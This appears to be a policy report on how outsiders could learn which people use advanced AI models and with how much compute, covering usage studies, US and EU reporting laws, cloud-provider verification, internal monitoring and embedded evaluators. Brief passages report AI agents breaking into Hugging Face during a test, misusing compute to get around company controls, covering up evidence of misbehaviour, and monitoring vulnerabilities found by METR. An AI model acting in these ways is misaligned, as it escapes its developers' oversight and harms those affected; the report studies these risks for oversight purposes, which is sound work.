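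OpenAI's study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), also used AI models to classify messages so that no researcher had to read them. By July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent about 18 billion messages a week. Over the previous year, the share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing accounted for nearly four-fifths of conversations. Programming accounted for 4.2 per cent of messages.

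These studies are good evidence about common uses, but they were not designed to find concentrated ones. OpenAI's covers personal accounts and excludes companies and governments. Neither company includes its own staff's use of unreleased models. Clio's minimum group size protects privacy by removing rare activities, which would include a dozen people planning how to get around a court.

Both companies also count conversations or messages instead of compute. One long software task can use as much compute as hundreds of quick questions but still count as one conversation.

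### Internal use and unreleased models

Developers have begun to publish figures on their use of AI in their own research, and each chooses what to measure. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings. It has also disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026).

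The two percentages differ so much because writing code is only part of leading a project. If a researcher decides what to test and leaves all the programming to Claude, the work would count as AI work in the code figure but not in the leadership figure. The leadership figure is more informative about power concentration because it bears on how much the company still needs its researchers' judgement. It is also easier to inflate, because someone has to decide what counts as leading a project.

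OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. This can't be compared with Anthropic's percentages, which describe how much work its systems did rather than what they can do. Epoch AI has a measure closer to actual use. It valued OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay, and in October 2026 found that the total had recently been doubling about every month. At that pace it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend must slow. The growth rate also doesn't show what share of OpenAI's compute the agents use, which could be a thousandth or a tenth.

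All these statements concern research and engineering. They do not cover what executives, lobbyists or security teams do with the models, or how much compute each group controls. The companies themselves do not always know how their models are being used. In several incidents in 2026, developers learned only afterwards what their agents had done.

Outsiders can judge a model's capabilities fairly well once it is on sale. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Researchers can also measure how far open-weight models lag behind the leading closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that in October the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks.

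That lag is a lower limit on the gap between the public and the developers, because it leaves out models the developers have not released. For those models, the main public sources are the developers' announcements and the safety documents that accompany them. These can come late, as they did for Mythos Preview. If a developer announced nothing, outsiders would have to guess from hiring, spending and rumours.

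### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers' openness since 2023. The December 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses 100 indicators to check whether 13 companies disclose particular facts about their flagship models and how they built and distribute them. The indicators cover subjects including training data, compute, risk reduction and the models' effects on the economy.

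The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI. Part of the overall decline may come from changes in method, because the researchers made some indicators stricter, added others on usage data and monitoring, and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. This makes the change in the average weaker evidence than the spread of scores within one year. Stanford University describes a top group, led by IBM, that scored around 75, a middle group around 35 and a bottom group around 15. All three groups faced the same indicators, so companies could disclose more if they wanted to.

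The areas where companies score lowest in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) include training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release. The last two are central to a report on who uses AI and with how much compute. But even a perfect score would leave much of such a report blank, because the index concerns flagship models. A company could earn full marks without mentioning a stronger model that it uses only internally.

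### The best available sources

| Item | Best public source | Period | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| World compute and its owners | Epoch AI's ownership estimates | End of 2025 | Fair; many chips have no known owner |
| One developer's total compute | Epoch AI's estimates for five companies | End of 2025 | Within a factor of about two; out of date quickly |
| Split between customers and other work | Anthropic's prospectus, through Tom's Hardware; press reports for OpenAI | First half of 2026; 2025 | Good for Anthropic's costs; weak for OpenAI |
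| Training compute of one closed model | Inference from company spending | 2025 | Poor |
| Customers' purposes | Anthropic's and OpenAI's studies of conversations | 2024–2025 | Good for common uses; rare ones missing |
| AI's share of internal research | Anthropic's and OpenAI's own statements | August–September 2026 | Each company defines and measures its own |
| Capabilities of unreleased models | Developers' announcements | When they choose | Incomplete, and hard to check |
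| Internal compute by team and purpose | No regular public source | – | – |

Outsiders know least about the last two rows, which is where exclusive access would appear. Their estimates depend on physical equipment and money, and neither has to change when a company reassigns its chips. If a developer moved half of the compute it uses for customer inference to a project for its chief executive, it would still rent the same chips, draw about the same power and pay the same cloud bill. The split in a prospectus like Anthropic's would eventually shift, but investors would see the change only after the quarter had ended, as a larger sum for research and development.

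## What do existing laws and agreements require to be reported?

None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to report which of its teams use an unreleased model or how much compute each team gets. Large developers must publish safety plans, report serious accidents and, in some places, summarise the risks of using their own models internally. The rules that came closest to covering users and compute were American national-security measures from 2023 and 2024, most of which no longer apply or never took effect.

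### The 2023 executive order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the Department of Commerce if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They had to describe how they protected the training process, who owned and possessed the weights, and how the model had performed in safety tests. These duties applied whether or not the company intended to release the model. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Wilful refusal can lead to a $10,000 fine or a year in prison.

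Anyone who acquired, built or held a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with fast internal connections. That is 100,000 H100-equivalents, at 10^15 operations per second each. Larkfield, the fictitious developer with 400,000, would have had to report each site above that size, but not what the chips were doing.

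In September 2024 Commerce proposed putting these duties on a regular schedule. Each quarter, companies would report any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. Commerce would then send them questions to answer within 30 days. The questions could cover other risks to national security, and might have covered internal use, although the proposal did not list it.

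A separate proposal from January 2024 would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to tell the Commerce Department when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would not have covered American customers, or foreign customers who only ran a model that someone else had trained.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalised either proposal. The cloud proposal also rested on an order that Trump had signed in 2021, so it kept part of its legal basis. In November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The rule is meant to enforce export controls and does not cover American developers' use of their own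 chips.

Under a 2022 law and guidance from the White House budget office, most federal agencies publish a yearly list of their AI uses and the purpose of each. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies leave out their national-security systems. The lists therefore omit the parts of government whose AI would matter most in a coup. They also have no field for the amount of compute, and an agency that leaves something out faces no fine.

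### California

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, is California's main law on advanced AI and took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

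California requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it reduces that risk, including when its own staff use the model. When it releases a model, it must also publish the intended uses, a summary of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU, where similar disclosures go directly to regulators. California lets developers redact trade secrets and security information if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

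A developer doesn't have to publish this report for a model it never releases. For internal use, SB 53 instead has large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months. This summary is the closest thing to a usage report in any American law now in force. But it covers the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk, so Larkfield could comply in full without naming any team or giving any compute figures.

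The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the summary further. It covers only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A coup could easily fall outside this definition, because a well-planned one might kill few people and a leader who uses AI to plan the seizure of a capital is supervising the AI. Economic dominance and gradual disempowerment also fall outside it, because they do not involve a single incident.

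The duty to report critical safety incidents has similar gaps. If an employee secretly retrained a model to obey him, SB 53 would treat the unauthorised change to its weights as a reportable incident only if it led to death or injury. If the chief executive had ordered the retraining, the change would not be unauthorised. The developer would also have to report the model if it used deception to defeat the developer's controls and clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe. That could cover some secret loyalties, provided somebody discovered them.

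SB 53 also forbids developers to silence or punish certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and share the complaints with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law lets them withhold a complaint from an officer or director accused in it but doesn't require them to, so a chief executive who abused his access could still learn of a complaint against him. The protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed the chief executive's office using an unusual number of chips would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law mainly protects reports of illegal acts, so it might not protect the engineer if the use was legal.

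SB 53 does not count lawful federal activity as a catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If a contract for a military project required secrecy, the developer might not have to tell California anything about the project.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amendments, copies most of California's definitions and duties.

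New York's original RAISE Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendment replaced compute with revenue as the test for which developers are large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Revenue is a poor way to identify developers with exclusive access to powerful models. An investor-funded laboratory could build the world's strongest model, but if it sold nothing and had no affiliate with much revenue, it would owe neither state a summary of its internal use.

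The two laws still differ in ways that affect who finds out what, and how soon:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the regulator accepts |
| Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Onward sharing of internal-use summaries | Not among the reports that the law lets officials pass on | To other government bodies, at the regulator's discretion |
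| Statement of ownership | None | Before a large developer builds or runs a frontier model in the state |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The figures for New York's penalties come from the bill summary on BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site. Anthropic's reported revenue for the third quarter of 2026 works out to $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine would not deter a company determined to hide something, though the company might fear the lawsuit and the publicity.

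The statement of ownership goes to the state's Department of Financial Services. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, it contains the developer's identity and contact details and, for private or closely held companies, who owns them. This is one of the few provisions in any of these laws about who controls an AI system, but it covers only a company's owners, who may not be the people who direct its models.

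New York may also keep its legislators better informed. From 2028, the department will send the leaders of both parties in both chambers a yearly report with aggregated incident data and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. Forethought wanted legislators from every major party among the trusted recipients, and this report would reach them, although at present it would include no usage figures.

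Illinois's SB 315 follows the California model and adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's survey of the new state laws. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal reporting channels and whistleblowers. The Illinois audits could make developers' reports more accurate, but they only check compliance with existing duties. Two California bills from 2025 also concerned outside scrutiny. As introduced, SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Neither bill proposed any reporting of users or their compute.

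### The White House accord and bills in Congress

No federal law has replaced the 2023 order. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Under the accord, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and sends the results to an independent committee of its board. The accord has no compute threshold or penalty, and it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method.

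Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as the company intends. If Larkfield's management had approved the chief executive's private use of an unreleased model, the controls would be working as intended. The findings stay with the company's board, and the accord does not require the board to tell the public, Congress or a regulator. The government has been secretive too. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

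Several bills in Congress would create binding duties, and most of them focus on disasters, as the states do. The House's FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would let the government ask a judge to halt a model likely to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

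The AI Kill Switch Act's definitions leave out internal use. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it in response to an incident that OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, in which an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model. The bill provides for fines of $2 million a day, but a company could still have no duty to report a similar break-in.

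Two recent proposals come closer to a usage report. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is reworking it to add disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not yet agreed to the changes. Either proposal would cover the "AI research" line of Larkfield's report, but not necessarily the lines for cybersecurity or the chief executive's office.

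### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it. It must also report serious incidents and keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, covering the model's design, intended tasks, tests, training compute and energy use. The documentation must give a figure for training compute, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires.

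Developers can follow a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market. The code requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation includes efforts to distort the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, so the code comes closer to addressing political power than the American laws do. But a safety report covers what a model could do, so it would not reveal that a particular office was using the model to manipulate these people.

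Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying, and it can evaluate the model. It must state the purpose and legal basis of each request for information. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a large company could be fined far more than in California or New York.

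These powers only partly cover internal use. The duties apply to models on the EU market, and the Act's preamble excludes a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes a company's political strategy might well be excluded. The Act also does not apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes.

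The EU also requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use to a European database every year, and the public sees aggregated figures. At about 1,453 watts per H100, that threshold is equivalent to only 344 chips. A US bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts, or roughly 34,000 H100s. Such figures would improve estimates of total compute but would not identify which tenant uses a building's chips or for what purpose.

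### Five questions

The table compares these measures on the five things a reader needs to know about concentrated power. It leaves out bills that have not passed.

| Measure | Who uses it? | Which capability? | For what? | How much compute? | Who receives the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | Only who holds the weights | Safety test results | No | Size of large clusters | Department of Commerce |
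| Cloud customer proposal, 2024 (never final) | Foreign customers | Models that could aid cyberattacks | Training only | No regular figure | Cloud company; Commerce for training runs |
| Federal AI inventories | The agency | Short description | Yes | No | Budget office and public |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No | Companies' own monitoring | No | No | The company's board |
| California, SB 53 | No | Summaries of catastrophic risk | Intended uses of released models | No | Public; emergency office for internal use |
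| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Only who owns the developer | Summaries of catastrophic risk | Intended uses of released models | No | Public; financial regulator for internal use |
| EU AI Act | No | Test results and serious incidents | Intended tasks | Total for training | AI Office |
| EU data-centre rules | Only who operates the building | No | No | Mainly energy use | European database; totals for the public |

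Laws written for advanced AI are designed mostly to address what a model can do and whether it could cause a disaster. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules, and traces the law to a report on frontier AI that the state's governor commissioned. The legislature did not set out to address power concentration.

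Measures written for other purposes already cover identity and scale. The 2023 order and the cloud proposal were responses to worries about foreign adversaries and theft, and the federal inventories were meant to make government accountable. So officials have thought it reasonable to require such information before. But no measure in the table requires reporting the user, the purpose and the amount of compute together, and none requires reporting the share of a developer's compute that goes to any one user.

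### Small amendments

California could close much of the gap by adding one sentence to the clause on internal-use summaries. That sentence would require each summary to also list each frontier model in internal use, the date that use began, the number of people with access, the largest users and their purposes, and how the developer divided its compute. Developers already send these summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which already has to protect them.

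Two further changes to SB 53 would make those figures more useful. The law lets officials send incident reports and whistleblower complaints to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, and it should let them send internal-use summaries too. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a developer's compliance with its own framework. That ban should also cover usage figures, because otherwise a developer might be able to report a false figure for the chief executive's office without breaking any rule.

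New York may be able to require reporting on users and compute without a new statute. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the ownership statement must contain all the information that the regulator requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the regulator's rulemaking powers as broad. The regulator could try to add fields for users and compute, although a developer might argue in court that the act is about catastrophes and doesn't cover them. Developers renew the statement only every two years, or when ownership or something else important changes. That would be too infrequent for a record of use, so the quarterly summary would be a better place for these fields if the courts allowed them.

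Both states could also define a large developer by its spending as well as its revenue, as Anthropic's proposals do. As Baker Botts describes them, the proposals cover a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. The 10^26 threshold would still miss strong models that need less compute to train.

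Adding the unlawful seizure of government power to the definition of catastrophic risk would be a bigger change. It would need its own clause, without the conditions about deaths, damage and human oversight. Developers would then have to address coups in their published frameworks, and SB 53 would protect whistleblowers who report preparations for one. Legislators would have to word the clause carefully to exclude ordinary campaigning and lobbying.

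In Washington, the simplest option would be for Trahan to extend her planned disclosures from AI that builds AI to every important internal use. The accord's signatories could act sooner, because they have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could have their outside auditors confirm who uses each unreleased model and with how much compute, though no signatory would be obliged to continue if the findings became embarrassing. In the EU, the Commission could seek some usage figures under its existing powers, but lawmakers would have to widen the Act to cover models used only inside the company.

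### Opposition

Opponents of reporting duties have mostly objected to cost, vagueness and conflicting rules. Trump's administration called the 2023 order a barrier to innovation. Hochul, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, objected that the first version of the RAISE Act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice because it thought the code was legally uncertain and went beyond the AI Act.

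The White House also opposed a Republican bill in Utah with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds as SB 53. In February 2026, the White House called the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill failed in the state senate. Its author, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants one national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued in a December 2026 debate that differing state rules would be hardest on small businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a weak argument against duties that apply only above $500 million in revenue. He also warned about differing definitions, which is more relevant because developers have no agreed way of dividing compute between training, experiments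 and inference. If two states set different rules for this, a company could have to keep two sets of figures that readers could not compare.

The association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the number depends on the association's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show what a quarterly list of internal users would cost.

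The federal fight over state AI laws could determine whether the small amendments are possible. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers, which could block an expanded internal-use summary in California or New York. The revision Trahan outlined in November would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but Trump can still veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

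## How could reported figures be collected and checked?

If California added users and compute to its quarterly summaries, officials would still have to decide whether to believe the figures. Much of the evidence they would need already exists, because companies keep records to bill customers, schedule work and pay for electricity. But the developer reporting the figures holds the records that identify users and their purposes.

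### From the chip to the report

Suppose Larkfield, the fictitious developer with 400,000 H100-equivalents, rents them all from a cloud company. Each chip leaves records at five points:

| Point | Record | Who holds it | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Invoice, serial number, delivery address | Seller and buyer | Who uses the chip after delivery |
| Data centre | Equipment inventory, electricity meter | Operator; electricity supplier | Which tenant's work used the power |
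| Rental | Chips assigned, hours, technical readings | Compute provider | Which team used the chips, and why |
| Job | Account, chips, duration, model version, tokens | Developer | Who gave the order, if people share accounts |
| User's account | Logins, requests, declared purpose | Developer | Whether the declared purpose is true |

A usage report would mostly summarise the developer's job and account records. A job scheduler is the program that assigns waiting jobs to free chips, so it has to track which account started each job, how many chips the job used and for how long. A team that ran one job on 2,000 chips for 50 hours used 100,000 chip-hours, which is an average of 46 chips over the 2,184 hours in a 91-day quarter. Adding up every team's jobs gives the figures for the report's compute field, and matching the jobs to the model logs gives the model version and the number of tokens.

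AI agents complicate the log's user field. An agent may start jobs under its own account, and those jobs may start further agents. Unless the log also names the person responsible for the first agent, the report could fail to show who was responsible for a large share of the compute.

### Reports from compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious transfers. Providers would secure their data centres, keep records on their largest customers, check what those customers declare and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. The proposal covers only customers with enough compute to work on the most advanced models. There are few such customers, so a provider could investigate each one thoroughly,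 including who ultimately owns it.

Heim and colleagues sketch a process in which a provider first lists which of its hardware configurations could train a frontier model. It then collects technical readings from known jobs on those configurations to learn how types of job differ. When a customer rents one of these configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity, asks what they intend to run, and compares the answer with readings from their job. If the two don't match, or the readings are unclear, the provider investigates.

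The provider can start estimating compute from its bills, which show how many chips the customer rented and for how long. Larkfield's 400,000 H100-equivalents could perform at most about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in a quarter at full speed, or about 9.4 × 10^26 at 30 per cent utilisation. Customers would find it very difficult or impossible to falsify the number of chips and hours, according to Heim and colleagues. If a usage report gives compute in H100-equivalents, it needs only those two figures, so the provider could confirm Larkfield's total without estimating utilisation.

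Providers can measure use more exactly with counters inside the chips, which record how many instructions the chips carry out. They can also measure memory traffic, network traffic and power. Power doesn't rise in direct proportion to the work a chip does, so the provider would have to calibrate that measurement for each type of chip. When customers rent "bare metal" machines, on which they control all the software, the provider sees less of what happens inside each machine but still runs the network between them.

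### Recognising the type of work

A large training run can be recognised by its pattern of chip use and data traffic. In 2024, it would typically have kept tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, regularly exchanging data with each other but little with the outside world. Inference for customers instead involves a constant flow of requests and answers. In interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, six providers indicated that the industry often already collects the data needed to see such patterns, because this data helps providers improve their services.

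The accuracy of automated classification is less certain. In a test cited by Heim and colleagues, software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster. Jobs are easier to classify in that setting than in a commercial data centre. In most studies of this kind, the researchers ran the jobs themselves, with standard software and only a few hardware configurations. Identifying the type of model is also a different task from distinguishing training from inference.

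Even 95 per cent accuracy could be too low for a regulator. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 declared jobs, ten of which have false labels, and its software is right 95 per cent of the time about both true and false labels. It would flag nine or ten of the false labels and about 50 of the true ones, so about five in six flags would be mistaken. That is manageable if a flag prompts further questions, but not if it triggers a penalty automatically.

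Reinforcement learning makes the classes harder to separate, because it mixes inference with training. A customer could also disguise a job, for instance by running the chips below capacity. That wastes money, which might deter a customer whose training run costs tens of millions of dollars.

Heim and colleagues also consider a customer who splits a training run among several providers to stay below a reporting threshold. They argue that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold were set just above current models, the customer would need more than ten suitable providers. The argument is weaker for inference, because copies of a model can work independently. A developer could spread its internal AI workforce over several providers with little loss of speed, so a regulator would have to add up each customer's compute across all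 of them.

A provider can identify the customer, confirm its total compute with good accuracy and roughly divide that total by type of work. It can't confirm which model Larkfield's cybersecurity team used or what the chief executive's office wanted. To do that, it would have to read the customer's code and data, which Heim and colleagues consider unacceptable.

### Developers that own their data centres

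Google and Meta run their own data centres, so no outside provider can contradict the figures they report. Epoch AI's estimates are also least certain for these two companies. When a provider has a close partnership with a customer and profits from its progress, both companies may prefer to file the same false figure. Heim and colleagues give OpenAI's ties to Microsoft and Anthropic's to Amazon as examples of such partnerships.

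The paper argues that companies should not escape the rules by classing their use of compute as internal. Google's data-centre division, for example, could report on Google DeepMind as it would on an outside customer. That would create a second set of figures, but the same executives could influence both. The paper therefore suggests further measures for such companies, including direct inspections, whistleblower schemes, and licences that a provider could lose for misreporting.

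A register requiring sellers to report every sale and transfer of advanced AI chips would let a regulator compare a company's purchases with the total in its usage report. The regulator could also compare that total with the electricity supplier's meter readings. Neither comparison would show how the company divides its chips among its teams, so for that the regulator would depend on people with access to the company's internal records.

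### Monitoring inside the developer

Developers have their own reasons to track compute. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting an unauthorised training run or using a great deal of inference to look for ways around the company's controls. It recommends that developers have this ability before agents do most of their research and engineering, which it defines as the point when losing the agents would hurt productivity more than dismissing half the engineers and researchers. The recommendation came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

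A tool that catches an AI agent's unauthorised training run could also catch an employee's. It needs a list of approved projects, a compute limit for each one, and an alarm that goes off when a job exceeds its project's limit or belongs to no approved project. The same data would provide most of what a usage report needs. But the tool would not flag a secret project that the chief executive had approved, because that project would be on the list.

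Recent tests suggest that internal monitoring isn't yet secure even against agents. In early 2026, a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, also found new vulnerabilities. That month METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged developers to protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

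Logs need protection from managers as well. Larkfield could compute a short digital fingerprint, or hash, of each day's log and send it to an outside body. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the log's contents, but if anyone later changed an entry, the log would no longer match the fingerprint and an auditor could detect the change. This would take few resources, but it wouldn't reveal entries that were false or missing from the start.

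### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI.

Six METR employees now have offices and equipment at Anthropic, with access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the group's material, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants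 s’installent chez Anthropic*.

This arrangement could suit a usage audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and presents giving evaluators access as the alternative. Reuters also doesn't list compute among the off-limits categories. But the ban on customer data could be an obstacle if it prevented METR from checking how much inference actually served customers.

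The first results show that readers would have to trust evaluators' conclusions without seeing much of the evidence. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a usage audit, evaluators might likewise confirm that no small group has exclusive access while the figures stay secret.

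METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May it reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report had relied partly on a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail. Job and token logs would be better evidence of how much people use a model, although they wouldn't show how much it helps them.

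Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

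OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of its models. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

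Zvi Mowshowitz argues on his blog thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that this falls well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read staff Slack messages and can speak only to certain people, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, with longer-term work to follow, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

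The published assignments at the two companies don't include verifying who uses the compute. That might be easier than the evaluators' current work. Evaluators and AI companies told NPR that the science is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Checking a usage report is closer to accounting, because the auditor compares records of past events.

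One set of questions could also cover several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month. A similar exercise on compute would give comparable figures for all four, including the two with their own data centres.

### Re-running samples of work

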